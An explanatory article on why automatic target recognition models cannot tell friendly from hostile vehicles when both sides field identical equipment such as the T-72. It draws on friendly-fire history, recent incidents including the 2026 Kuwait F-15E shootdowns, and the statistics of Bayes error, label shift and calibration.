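# Machine recognition of military equipment that both sides use

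## What is a recognition model asked to decide when both sides use the same equipment?

Automatic target recognition software finds and names objects in data from cameras, radar and other sensors. The field grew out of the search for enemy bombers on radar during the Second World War. Most current systems use machine learning, so they learn what a tank looks like from labelled images instead of following hand-written rules. Armies want such software because drones and vehicle-mounted cameras produce more footage than people can watch. But in many wars both sides operate the same tanks, aircraft and drones, so a model may name a vehicle correctly and still assign it to the wrong army.

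Russia and Ukraine both operate the T-72, a Soviet tank of the 1970s. Suppose two T-72s left the same factory in the same year, one now serves in each army, and neither has a marking large enough for a camera to pick out at the distance in question. The same drone films both from the same height and in the same light. A good model labels each "T-72" and is right both times. If its user wants "friendly" or "hostile" instead, the model would have to give different answers to two images that contain no useful difference. It will give the same answer for both tanks and be wrong about one of them.

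### From a signature to a label

The drone's camera records each tank's signature, which is whatever a sensor picks up from an object: its shape and colour in visible light, its heat in infrared, the radio energy it reflects back to a radar. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a report to the US Congress on friendly fire, explains that longer waves pass more easily through small particles, so infrared penetrates smoke that looks solid to the eye, and radar penetrates rain that stops infrared. But longer waves usually give less detail, because the finest detail a sensor can resolve depends on the ratio of the wavelength to the width of its lens or antenna. A thermal camera working at 10 micrometres can, at best, resolve detail about twenty times coarser than a visible-light camera working at 0.5 micrometres through a lens of the same width. (Some imaging radars get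 round this limit by combining echoes from along a flight path.) The small things that might distinguish one army's T-72 from the other's, such as a painted symbol or an extra bracket on the turret, are the first to disappear as the distance grows.

A supervised classifier turns a signature into a label. It is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, and its developers train it on images to which people have already attached the right label. For each image the model computes a raw score z(k) for every label k on its list, then converts the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

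p(k) = exp z(k) / Σ exp z(j), with the sum running over all the labels j.

Training compares these numbers with the label a person attached to the image. If the image shows a T-72 and the model gave "T-72" only 0.2, training shifts the model's adjustable numbers slightly so that "T-72" would score higher for the same image next time. The usual measure of error is −log p(correct label), and training lowers its average over the collection. In use, the model returns the label with the largest p, and many systems display that p as a confidence score.

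A confidence score of 0.97 for "T-72" means that the image fits what the model has learned about images with that label far better than it fits the other labels on the list. The score gives no information about the crew. Because the scores must add up to one over the listed labels, a vehicle that belongs to none of them still receives a label, sometimes with a high score. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, criticises established methods of combining evidence for the same reason. They divide all belief among the listed possibilities, and so favour the best fit even where nothing fits well.

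### What it is and whose it is

In this field, target recognition normally means type recognition, which is deciding what an object is. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020), which describes a Lockheed Martin system, defines the task as finding objects in an image and sorting them into a class, such as "airplane", or a type, such as the C-130 cargo plane. The labels in recent military work follow the same pattern. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, uses two collections in which no label names an army. One has 18 vehicle classes, including the T-62, T-72, T-90 and Leopard 2, and the other has labels for function, such as "military truck".

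Equipment types can be specified at several levels of detail. Farrell describes the scheme of Link 16, a military data network, which runs from category (air, land, surface) through platform (fighter, destroyer) to specific type (F-16). Software in the field may not reach the more specific levels. Melfi and David, observers at a US Army training centre in Germany, report in *Is That T-72 Friendly?* that units there tried AI tools for vehicle identification and found that the tools could tell tracked vehicles from wheeled ones and little more.

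Allegiance is whether an object is friendly, hostile or neutral. Combat identification is the whole process, human and technical, by which a force decides the allegiance of what it has detected. The Office of Technology Assessment describes it as combining a general picture of where everyone is with specific information about the object in view. Its report lists the questions in order: whether the blob in the thermal sight is a warm rock or a vehicle, whether the vehicle has wheels or tracks, whether a tracked vehicle is a tank or a personnel carrier, whether the tank is of foreign or American make, and whether a foreign tank belongs to an ally or to the enemy. A sharper image helps with every question except the last, where it helps only if the two armies' tanks differ visibly.

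A footnote in the same report compares a photo analyst with a gunner, which helps explain how the field chose its labels. An analyst studying a reconnaissance photograph of the enemy's interior assumes that every vehicle in it is the enemy's, and wants to know whether it is a truck or a tank and which model. For someone about to fire, that distinction may matter much less, and the hard part is telling whose vehicle it is. Lists of types therefore suit the analyst, but a gunner can use them to identify a vehicle's side only if the two sides use different types.

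### How a system gets from type to side

Developers can train a model directly on the labels "friendly" and "hostile". Parrish, Corns and Schreiner (2025), in *Analyzing Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) of Armored Vehicles*, did this with 1,066 photographs of armoured vehicles. They labelled all 497 images of Western-made equipment "friend" and all 569 images of equipment of Warsaw Pact origin "foe". They adapted eight image models pretrained on everyday pictures, and the best reached 85% accuracy on the validation images and 91% on the test images.

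That 91% is weak evidence, since the paper's test scores all fit a test set of just 32 images, of which the best model would have got 29 right. The bigger problem is that the folders sort vehicles by where their designs come from, so the model learned to tell Western designs from Warsaw Pact designs. Labelling the second folder "foe" adds an assumption that no photograph can confirm or refute. Under this rule, a Ukrainian T-72 belongs in the "foe" folder and a Leopard 2 captured by Russia belongs under "friend". Parrish and his co-authors note that arms sales across borders have made visual identification harder, and they judge the accuracy too low for many combat situations.

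The alternative separates the two steps. A model recognises the type, and the system then looks it up in a list of enemy equipment. This approach is older than deep learning. In the version that the Office of Technology Assessment describes, the system identifies an aircraft's type by comparing its radar return with a library of stored returns, then infers its side from the type. The library has to cover dozens of aircraft, each in several configurations and from every angle.

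Both arrangements fail to distinguish identical T-72s on opposite sides, but the assumption that a vehicle's type reveals its side is easier to spot in a list. An officer who reads the list can notice that the T-72 belongs on both sides of it. When developers train a model directly on the labels "friendly" and "hostile", the assumption lies in how somebody sorted the training images, and after training it is spread over millions of numbers that no one can interpret by reading them.

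### The two directions of error

If the training images of T-72s all came from the enemy's army, the model learns to associate the T-72's appearance with the label "hostile" and will label a friendly T-72 hostile. This friendly-as-hostile error is the one that risks fratricide, an attack by a force on its own side or its allies. If the images all came from the developers' own army, which is plausible because an army can easily photograph its own vehicles, the model learns to label T-72s friendly and will do the same for an enemy T-72. This is the hostile-as-friendly error. The lookup version makes the same errors, depending on which list the T-72 is on.

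Labelling a friend hostile and labelling an enemy friendly are both safety matters. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that the relative harm of the two errors varies with the situation. A navy defending an aircraft carrier treats an approaching aircraft as hostile until it is shown to be friendly, since a single attacker that gets through can disable the ship. Fighters defending a wide area with further defences behind it can treat an aircraft as friendly until it is shown to be hostile, because the next layer of defence may stop an attacker they let through. A single accuracy figure hides this difference because it counts both errors equally.

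Many of the objects in a war zone belong to neither side. *MIL-STD-2525C*, the US standard for military map symbols, has the categories friend, neutral, unknown and hostile, and applies them to civilian aircraft, merchant ships and cars as well as to military units. A recognition model with only the labels "friendly" and "hostile" must assign one of them to a farmer's pickup. Some studies drop the distinction between civilian and military. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) merged cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into a single "vehicle" class to test models trained on civilian images. That is reasonable for measuring whether software can detect a vehicle, but a high score on such a test does not help decide whether anyone may shoot at it. A pickup is a harder case than a tank because soldiers on both sides and civilians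 may all drive the same model of pickup.

### Generalisation and distribution shift

A model generalises when it performs well on cases that were not in its training data. How much a good result proves depends on how different those cases are from the training cases. In MSTAR, a well-known collection of radar images of vehicles, the difference can be small. In the version that *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) uses, every T-72 image shows the same tank, serial number A64. The radar looked down at 17 degrees for the 299 training images and at 15 degrees for the 274 test images. A good test result therefore shows that the model can recognise the same tank from a slightly different angle, but it is weak evidence that the model can recognise other T-72s.

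Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train a model and the data it processes in use. If x is an image and y its correct label, a shift occurs when the joint probability P(x, y) differs between training and use. Since P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), the difference can lie in either factor.

A change in P(x) is a change in the images, such as snow, smoke, a new camera or a tank half hidden by a hedge. Alblas and colleagues write that AI models typically generalise poorly to data unlike their training data. They ran a general-purpose model, without further training, on images of vehicles cut out of three public videos from Ukraine. It named the vehicle's function correctly in 81% of cases in the first video, 45% in the second and 88% in the third, and they link the differences to video quality. The collection has only 289 images and includes no test of allegiance.

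A change in P(y | x) is a change in the right answer for the same image. This seldom happens in type recognition, because a T-72 is a T-72 in any country and any decade, but it is routine for allegiance. A model that a NATO army had trained in 1985 to call every T-72 hostile would have been right nearly every time along the border between the two German states. The Czech Republic brought T-72s into NATO when it joined in 1999. In Allied Spirit 25-01, a recent exercise that Melfi and David describe, Czech T-72s served on the friendly side, and the opposing force also had T-72s. The 1985 model would be wrong about the Czech tanks even if it correctly recognised each one as a T-72. Training it on more varied photographs, the standard remedy for problems with weather and cameras, would not have helped.

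### How both sides come to have the same equipment

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a weapon's type was an easy and reliable way to identify its side during the Cold War, because NATO forces had NATO weapons and Warsaw Pact forces had Warsaw Pact weapons. This method depended on a political arrangement that has ended. A shared platform is a type of equipment that both sides operate in the same conflict, and armies come to share equipment in several ways.

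The plainest reason two sides have the same equipment is that they inherited it from the same source. Russia and Ukraine both inherited the Soviet Union's arsenal. Writing for the defence publisher Janes in the first days of the full-scale invasion, Williams and Rands (2022) noted that much of the equipment on the two sides was of the same type or design lineage. They added that, apart from national modifications and markings, the two armies' vehicles can be hard to tell apart at the ranges at which modern weapons engage. Exports can also put the same equipment on both sides, even when the countries have no shared history. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had the same Soviet tanks as Syria and flew the same French-made aircraft as France, and both countries were in the coalition against it.

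An army can also capture individual vehicles and put them to use, sometimes within days. German units in the Second World War drove captured Soviet T-34 tanks into battle, with large crosses painted on them so that other Germans would not fire on them. Both sides can also buy the same commercial drones, without inheriting or capturing them. Russian and Ukrainian units have both flown the DJI Mavic, a small quadcopter that its Chinese manufacturer sells to photographers. Two Mavics can be more alike than any two tanks that have been repaired separately for forty years.

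Two sides can therefore share equipment to different degrees. The Office of Technology Assessment observes that the same type of aircraft in two air forces may have different engines, weapons and radios, and a tank that one army has rebuilt may look quite different from the same model in the other army. A model can learn from such differences when the sensor can detect them. The two T-72s in the drone's camera had no such differences.

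## When has shared or similar equipment led to mistaken identity?

Soldiers mistook friends for enemies long before they had recognition software, so the history of friendly fire gives some idea of how much harm shared equipment can do. But armies count friendly fire badly, especially when both sides use the same weapons.

### How often armies hit their own side

Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24%. Military writers had usually attributed about 2% of casualties to friendly fire. A congressional committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment to study the problem, and the agency found that 2% was too low in every case where somebody had examined the casualties closely.

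| Casualties examined | Number | Share hit by their own side |
|---|---|---|
| One US battalion, New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 353 | 14% |
| US forces on Bougainville, 1944 | 1,778 | 12% |
| Autopsies from Bougainville, 1944 | 91 | 24% |
| Parts of five US Army divisions, Vietnam, 1967–69 | 5,993 | 11% |
| Autopsies from Vietnam, 1967–68 | 500 | 10% |
| All US forces, Gulf War, 1991 | 613 | 17% |

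These figures use a narrow US Army definition of fratricide, firing on friendly people or equipment in the belief that they are the enemy, except for the Gulf War row, which includes a few accidents. The older surveys cover a handful of units, mostly in jungle, so the agency's suggestion that 15 to 20% may be normal is an educated guess. The Gulf War share was high partly because Iraqi fire killed so few Americans that even rare mistakes by US gunners would have produced a high percentage of friendly-fire deaths.

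Many cases go unrecorded. In 1758 two British detachments in Pennsylvania, one of them under George Washington, apparently mistook each other for the French in fog, and their exchange of fire killed between 13 and 40 men. Washington left the mistake out of his reports the next day. During the Vietnam War, US casualty forms still had no entry for friendly fire, and the army filed such deaths under headings like "misadventure".

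Even an honest investigator needs evidence of who fired. After a night battle off Guadalcanal, the crew of the US cruiser *Atlanta* found nineteen hits from shells containing green dye, the colour that another US cruiser, the *San Francisco*, used to mark its splashes. In the Gulf War, only US tanks fired depleted-uranium shells, which leave traces of uranium on whatever they hit. For the Vietnam figures in the table, researchers similarly counted wounds from four kinds of weapon that almost certainly belonged to US or allied troops, including the M16 rifle and the Claymore mine.

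All of these methods need a weapon that only one side has. When both armies fire the same Soviet-designed shells, a shell fragment found in a wreck is little evidence of which side fired it. So a low count of friendly-fire incidents in such a war would be weak evidence that few occurred.

Misidentification is one of several causes of friendly fire. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduces a US Army breakdown of 58 incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam in which the shooters fired directly at a target. The Army attributed 45% to poor coordination, 26% to misidentification and 19% to inexperience, with the rest unexplained. The agency warns that such categories are somewhat arbitrary. For example, a lost gunner who fires on a friendly tank has both made a navigation error and failed to recognise the tank.

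Training exercises give more detail, because instruments record who shot whom. At the US Army's National Training Center in California, soldiers fight mock battles with lasers attached to their guns. A RAND study of 83 battalion-sized battles there found 18 cases of fratricide. In half of them, the shooter would have held fire if he had known where a neighbouring friendly unit was. In a third, he would have needed to know the position of a single stray vehicle. In the remaining sixth, the friendly vehicle was close to opposing ones, and only an identification friend or foe (IFF) device would have been sure to prevent the mistake. With IFF, a friendly craft identifies itself by sending a coded reply to a coded radio question.

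The breakdown covers only eighteen cases, and preliminary data from a similar centre at Hohenfels in Germany suggested that misidentification mattered more there than disorientation. But the breakdown still helps to show when shared equipment leads to mistakes. A gunner who knows that every vehicle in a valley is friendly will hold fire whatever the vehicles look like. If friends and enemies are mixed together, he has to rely much more on appearance, which is of little use when both sides drive the same tank.

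### Cases with shared or similar equipment

Russian and Ukrainian forces were taking precautions against confusion within days of the full-scale invasion in February 2022. Williams and Rands describe spray-painted markings on Russian vehicles and fluorescent armbands on Ukrainian soldiers. The markings and armbands suggest that both armies expected trouble telling friend from enemy, but they don't measure how often it happened. The article's only friendly-fire example is an unverified report that the Russian Navy had shot down a Russian aircraft over the Black Sea. Williams and Rands thought such an incident should be fairly easy to avoid, since aircraft carry IFF transponders.

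They considered the problem much harder on the ground, where they put more weight on discipline and on systems that track friendly units. Both armies can jam the satellite navigation and radio links that such tracking needs. Their account does not involve machine learning. They show that the conditions for mistaken identity existed, but do not establish how many people died as a result.

The evidence of losses is more direct for drones. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio, has said that Ukrainian anti-drone crews sometimes shoot down Ukrainian drones, according to 112.ua's *Why Ukraine's Anti-Drone Systems Sometimes Target Their Own UAVs*. The crews have very little time to decide what they are looking at. Some of the drones cost as much as $300,000. In these cases people misidentify the aircraft, and the article mentions no learned model.

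Beskrestnov also described the opposite error. Interceptor pilots often hesitate to attack an unfamiliar aircraft because it might be an expensive drone from one of Ukraine's intelligence services. Some of the aircraft they spare may be Russian drones returning home. When crews are unsure, some mistake friendly aircraft for hostile ones and others do the reverse, depending on which error they fear more.

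This evidence has limits. 112.ua took the story from another news outlet, TSN, and does not say how many drones were lost. It also describes the two sides' drones as similar-looking, not identical. Some of the losses may come from unfamiliarity: Beskrestnov said that he would himself struggle to recognise a Switchblade, an American attack drone, if he had not studied it. Better training could help pilots recognise a Switchblade, but it could not help them tell which side a DJI Mavic belongs to, because both armies fly that model.

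The Office of Technology Assessment describes similar losses in 1940, during the Battle of Britain, when Canadian Hurricane fighters attacked three Bristol Blenheims, British twin-engined aircraft that looked much like the German Junkers Ju 88. One section dived on the Blenheims, and its leader realised his mistake at the last second and pulled away, but the next section attacked. The Blenheims had fired coloured flares to identify themselves, but the pilots mistook them for machine-gun fire. One Blenheim blew up in the air and the other two crash-landed.

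The pilots inferred the aircraft's side from its shape. The flares were supposed to correct such an error, but the pilots had already decided that they were looking at Germans and read the flares as further proof. The two types differed, and the leader of the first section told them apart at close range. If both air forces had flown Blenheims, a closer look at the aircraft's shape would not have prevented the mistake.

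The coalition shot down none of its own aircraft in the 1991 air war over Iraq, even though Iraq and France flew some of the same types. The Office of Technology Assessment attributes this to very restrictive rules about when pilots could fire, which were possible because the coalition gained control of the air so quickly. The same rules may have made coalition fighters less effective. Some critics alleged that strict identification requirements let an Iraqi fighter escape and later shoot down a US Navy jet. The Department of Defense was uncertain but believed that a surface-to-air missile had hit the jet.

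A force whose allies fly the same types of aircraft as the enemy can avoid shooting them down if it is willing and able to let doubtful targets go. Ukrainian drone crews are in a worse position, because a Russian drone they let go may attack someone.

### Cases in which the equipment differed

People also make this mistake when the two sides' equipment looks nothing alike. In May 1941, torpedo bombers from the British carrier *Ark Royal* were hunting the German battleship *Bismarck* when they attacked the British cruiser *Sheffield* by mistake. Their torpedoes missed. The *Sheffield* did not resemble the *Bismarck*, but the crews expected to find the *Bismarck* and assumed that they had.

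Expectation also caused several of the Gulf War deaths. On the night of 27 February 1991, US tanks fired on five American M1A1 tanks and five Bradley infantry vehicles that were fighting Iraqi forces, killing six soldiers and wounding 25. Iraq had neither type, but in poor visibility the gunners did not use the differences between American and Iraqi vehicles to tell them apart.

In another incident from the same war, a difference in equipment did prevent an attack. A group of US tanks had stopped to let a second unit catch up, and radio messages reported that all of the second unit's vehicles were behind them. Two Iraqi T-55 tanks then crossed in front, and the Americans destroyed them. Minutes later two more armoured vehicles appeared, heading the same way. The situation suggested that they belonged with the T-55s, but one gunner saw on his thermal sight that they had hot wheels, which was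 characteristic of US infantry fighting vehicles, and called out to hold fire. The vehicles were scouts from the second unit that had strayed ahead of where everyone believed they were.

In this case the reported positions were wrong and the direction of travel was misleading, and only the vehicles' heat signature corrected the mistake. An army that shares a platform with its enemy loses that cue. If the scouts had been Syrian allies in the same Soviet tanks as the Iraqis, the gunner would have looked at the screen just as carefully and seen nothing to make him hesitate.

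Electronic identification can also fail. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both men on board. According to inquiries summarised in New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, the Tornado's transponder failed to identify it as friendly, and the Patriot crew apparently lacked both sufficient training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the attack.

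A missing IFF reply is hard to interpret, because neither an enemy aircraft nor a friendly one with a broken transponder will respond. The Office of Technology Assessment had noted ten years earlier that a lack of response could be used to classify an aircraft as hostile, but that most shooters would hesitate to fire on that basis alone. With better training, the Patriot crew might have treated the missing reply as a reason for doubt. New Lines Magazine's summary of the inquiries does not attribute the mistake to a learned model.

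The US Navy made a similar mistake in December 2024, when the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 fighter returning to its carrier after a mission against the Houthis in Yemen. Both aviators ejected safely. According to New Lines Magazine, the ship's crew mistook the jet for a Houthi missile, so they were wrong about what it was as well as whose it was. Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, reports that a Navy investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment behind the incident. A navy can fix those faults, and they would have been dangerous whatever aircraft the Houthis had.

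### Kuwait, March 2026

In the most recent large case, which is also the least explained, three American F-15E fighters came down over Kuwait at about seven in the morning on 2 March 2026, the third day of a US war against Iran. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a press release from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, states that Kuwaiti air defences "mistakenly shot down" the jets during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM added that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident and that the cause was under investigation. Jennings (2026), in *US F-15Es shot down by Kuwaiti ‘friendly fire’, crews eject*, pointed out that neither CENTCOM nor Kuwait's defence ministry had said which unit fired.

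The more detailed accounts come from anonymous sources. Some told Air & Space Forces Magazine, published by a US airmen's association, that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. CENTCOM declined to comment, according to the magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. Three sources told the Wall Street Journal that a single F/A-18 had shot down all three jets with three missiles. TWZ repeated this account in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) but could not confirm it.

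In June, three men who said they were Iranian pilots gave their own version on state television. They claimed to have flown two F-5 fighters into Kuwait below 50 feet to bomb a US base, and to have caused so much confusion that a Kuwaiti jet fired on the Americans. They had an obvious interest in taking the credit, and even if they did fly the raid, they could not have known why a Kuwaiti pilot fired. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, reports their account only as a claim and notes that the Wall Street Journal's account was still uncorroborated.

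It is unclear which safeguard failed. A former US Air Force fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot on air-defence duty should first send an IFF query, then go and look at the aircraft if no friendly reply comes back. Nobody has said publicly whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. The former pilot thought an F-15E would be hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. He also guessed that the shooter had fired small heat-seeking missiles from behind, because everyone had ejected safely.

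If he is right, the shooter may have been close enough to see the aircraft, which would mean that the visual check failed or that nobody made it. His claim is a guess, and so is this inference from it. There is better evidence that Kuwaiti forces were under strain, since an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before.

No findings from the investigation had become public by early October 2026. In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that the US Congressional Research Service lists the three jets as losses to friendly fire. That matches CENTCOM's statement but does not explain the shooting. New Lines Magazine linked the incident to AI in the title of its article, but neither CENTCOM's statement nor Air & Space Forces Magazine's report mentions any AI system. Until the cause is published, the Kuwait incident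 is evidence that allies under attack can misidentify each other's aircraft, but it should not count as evidence about recognition models.

### Has a learned model made this mistake?

None of these accounts contains a confirmed case of a learned model confusing the two sides because they used the same equipment. Such cases may still exist, either unpublished or published elsewhere, and there are good reasons they would be hard to find.

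This is partly because people still make many of the decisions about allegiance. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes Ukrainian drones that lock on to a target and fly the last few hundred metres by themselves. Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, told the BBC that his country did not yet have drones that could find and destroy targets entirely on their own, though development was nearly finished. He also said that AI analyses more than 50,000 video streams from the front every month, identifies targets and places them on a map. If a model marked a Ukrainian vehicle as Russian and a soldier then attacked it, an investigator might well record the attack as the soldier's mistake.

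Weapons with more autonomy could leave even less evidence. Beskrestnov showed the BBC a captured Russian drone that could find and attack targets without help. It neither sent nor received signals, which protected it from jamming. If a drone like that hit a Russian vehicle, the drone's operators would receive no picture of the target, and the explosion might destroy any data stored on board.

The Ukrainian developer DevDroid makes remotely controlled machine guns that use AI to detect and track people, but the guns have no automatic firing option because of the risk of mistaken identity. Vadym, a DevDroid employee who did not give his surname, told the BBC that AI might fail to distinguish a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian because the two may be wearing the same uniform. He described no incident in which this had happened. He said that DevDroid could enable automatic fire, but that it first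 needed more experience and more feedback from ground forces to understand when the feature would be safe.

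## Could any model separate the two sides from identical signatures?

Feedback from soldiers can correct many faults in a recognition model, but no amount of feedback or training can teach it to separate the two sides' equipment if the signatures are identical. A short calculation shows why.

### The lowest possible error

A drone's camera picks out a T-72, and the operator wants to know how likely the tank is to be hostile. The answer depends partly on the base rate, h, which is the share of T-72s in that place and at that time that are hostile. It also depends on how often each side's T-72s produce the signature on the screen. Write x for the signature, H for hostile and F for friendly, and leave neutral owners aside. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

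P(H | x) = h · P(x | H) / [h · P(x | H) + (1 − h) · P(x | F)]

Here P(x | H) is the probability that a hostile T-72 produces the signature x, and P(x | F) is the same for a friendly one. If the two are equal for every signature, they cancel, and the right-hand side becomes h / (h + 1 − h), which is h. An operator who knows that 30% of the T-72s in the sector are hostile should still put the probability at 30% after seeing a tank's signature.

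The two sides' signatures can be identical even if individual T-72s look different, as long as differences such as dented mudguards and fresh paint are equally common in both armies.

The same rule is often easier to use with odds. The odds that the tank is friendly after we see its signature are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio P(x | F) / P(x | H), which is the probability of the signature if the tank is friendly divided by its probability if the tank is hostile. If the two sides' signatures are identical, the ratio is 1, so the odds stay the same, even after ten more photographs of the same tank.

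Many users want a label instead of a probability. To make the fewest errors, a model should pick the more probable side for each signature, and it will be wrong whenever the less probable side is the true one. Adding up those errors over all possible signatures gives

R* = Σ min[h · P(x | H), (1 − h) · P(x | F)]

Statisticians call R* the Bayes error. *Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a lower bound on any classifier's error. With identical signatures, it equals the smaller of the hostile share, h, and the friendly share, 1 − h, and the same limit applies to a person looking at the same screen. If 30% of the tanks are hostile, the most accurate rule is to call every tank friendly, which misclassifies the 30% that are hostile.

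If the signatures differ somewhat, the limit depends on how much they differ. When the two sides have equal numbers of T-72s,

R* = ½ · (1 − TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between the two sides' signatures. To picture it, take all the signatures that are more common among hostile tanks than among friendly ones. TV is the share of hostile tanks with a signature from that group, minus the share of friendly tanks with one. It is 0 if the two sides' signatures are identical and 1 if no signature ever occurs on both sides. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also describe it in terms of pairs. Match each hostile tank with a friendly tank that has exactly the same signature, for as long as such partners last, and TV is the share of tanks left without a partner.

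Suppose that a bracket on the turret shows in 30% of images of hostile T-72s and 10% of images of friendly ones, and that nothing else differs. Then the total variation distance (TV) between the two sides' images is 0.2, and with equal numbers on both sides the best possible model is wrong 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

When the two sides have unequal numbers of a vehicle, such a clue may not reduce the errors at all. *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (2014) gives the formula for that case. If 90% of the T-72s in a sector are hostile, a tank without the bracket still has an 87.5% chance of being hostile. The best rule is therefore to call every tank hostile, with or without the bracket, which is wrong 10% of the time, as it would be if the bracket did not exist.

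### A thousand tanks

Suppose the two sides' T-72s have identical signatures, and developers train a model on 1,000 of them, of which 900 are hostile. Training lowers the average of −log p(correct label). If the model gives every tank the same probability q of being hostile, that average is −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.9. A well-trained model therefore gives each T-72 a 90% probability of being hostile, labels all of them "hostile", and is right 90% of the time.

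An army then uses the model in a sector with 300 hostile and 700 friendly T-72s. The images look the same as in training, so the model again gives each tank a 90% probability of being hostile. It labels all of them "hostile" and is correct for 30% of them.

Researchers call this label shift, meaning that the shares of the classes change but each class looks the same as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) illustrates it with a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays and is trained when 0.1% of patients have the disease. During an outbreak, pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray but is far more common, so the model will tend to underestimate the chance of pneumonia in doubtful cases, and with identical T-72s every case is doubtful.

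A user who knows the new shares can correct the model without retraining it. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) gives a formula that multiplies the model's probability for each label by the label's new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results to sum to one. For "hostile" this gives 0.9 × 0.3/0.9 = 0.3, and for "friendly" 0.1 × 0.7/0.1 = 0.7. The corrected model therefore gives every T-72 a 30% probability of being hostile and labels all of them "friendly".

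| Setting | Label for all 1,000 T-72s | Right | Friendly-as-hostile errors | Hostile-as-friendly errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data: 900 hostile, 100 friendly | Hostile | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| New sector: 300 hostile, 700 friendly | Hostile | 300 | 700 | 0 |
| New sector with the base rate corrected | Friendly | 700 | 0 | 300 |

The correction is useful because it removes 400 errors, but it still leaves all 300 hostile tanks in the sector labelled friendly. The model separates the two sides no better than it did before. Labelling 300 tanks "hostile" at random to match the true total would be worse, producing about 420 errors, half of them friendly tanks labelled hostile.

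Counting errors also treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Suppose a commander thinks that missing a hostile tank does three times as much harm as attacking a friendly one. On paper, he should then label all 1,000 tanks hostile, because attacking his own 700 tanks counts as 700 units of harm, while missing the 300 hostile ones counts as 900. Weighting the errors changes which single label is best for all the tanks, but it does not help anyone tell them apart.

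The bracket from the earlier example would help a little here, though not every commander would welcome the result. Of the 1,000 tanks, 160 would show it, 90 hostile and 70 friendly. Labeling every tank friendly produces 300 errors, all of them hostile tanks labeled friendly. Labeling the 160 hostile and the rest friendly reduces the total to 280, but 70 of those errors are friendly tanks labeled hostile.

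### Where the new base rate comes from

The model cannot supply the 30% figure that the correction needed, although users can often estimate new shares from unlabelled images. Suppose tests have shown that a different model labels 80% of hostile tanks and 10% of friendly tanks "hostile". In a new sector, it labels 31% of all tanks "hostile". The hostile share h must then satisfy 0.8h + 0.1(1 − h) = 0.31, so h is 0.3. Lipton and colleagues developed this method for any number of classes, and it works even with an inaccurate model.

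The model trained on identical T-72s labels 100% of both hostile and friendly tanks "hostile". The equation becomes h + (1 − h) = 1, which is true for every value of h. Lipton and colleagues state that their method is invalid if the classifier cannot distinguish the classes at all. A better method would not help, because *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) and *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2025) show that unlabelled data can determine the shares only if the classes' signature distributions are linearly independent. For two classes, this means that the distributions differ.

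Software may still return a number. Zhang and colleagues describe a widely used method that starts from the training shares, uses them to work out a probability for each image, averages those probabilities to get new shares, and repeats until the shares stop changing. With identical signatures, the shares never change, so the method would report 90% hostile in every sector, including the one where the true share is 30%.

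Monitoring has the same limitation. Lipton and colleagues propose checking for label shift by comparing how often a model assigns each label in use with how often it assigned that label on data like its training set. The T-72 model labels every tank "hostile" in both cases, so the check would not detect a fall from 90% to 30% in the share of tanks that are actually hostile.

Someone has to estimate the base rate, here the share of tanks that are enemy, from information outside the images, such as reports of which units are in the sector. An error in that estimate causes the same error in the corrected probability. The label is less sensitive to such errors, because the model calls every tank friendly whenever the estimate is below 50%.

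### Why high confidence can be wrong

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its predictions are true. For example, 90% of the tanks to which it gives a 90% probability of being hostile should be hostile. The T-72 model was perfectly calibrated on its training data, although it could not tell hostile tanks from friendly ones.

Calibration is measured over groups of cases, so it gives little information about how well a model separates the cases within a group. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) gives an extreme example. If half the items belong to each of two classes, an output of 50% for every item is perfectly calibrated, even when the classes differ so clearly that a good model would make no errors. Garg and colleagues note more generally that a model with zero calibration error may still be far from the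 true probabilities. A calibrated 50% may therefore mean that the two armies' tanks are identical, or that the developers trained a poor model.

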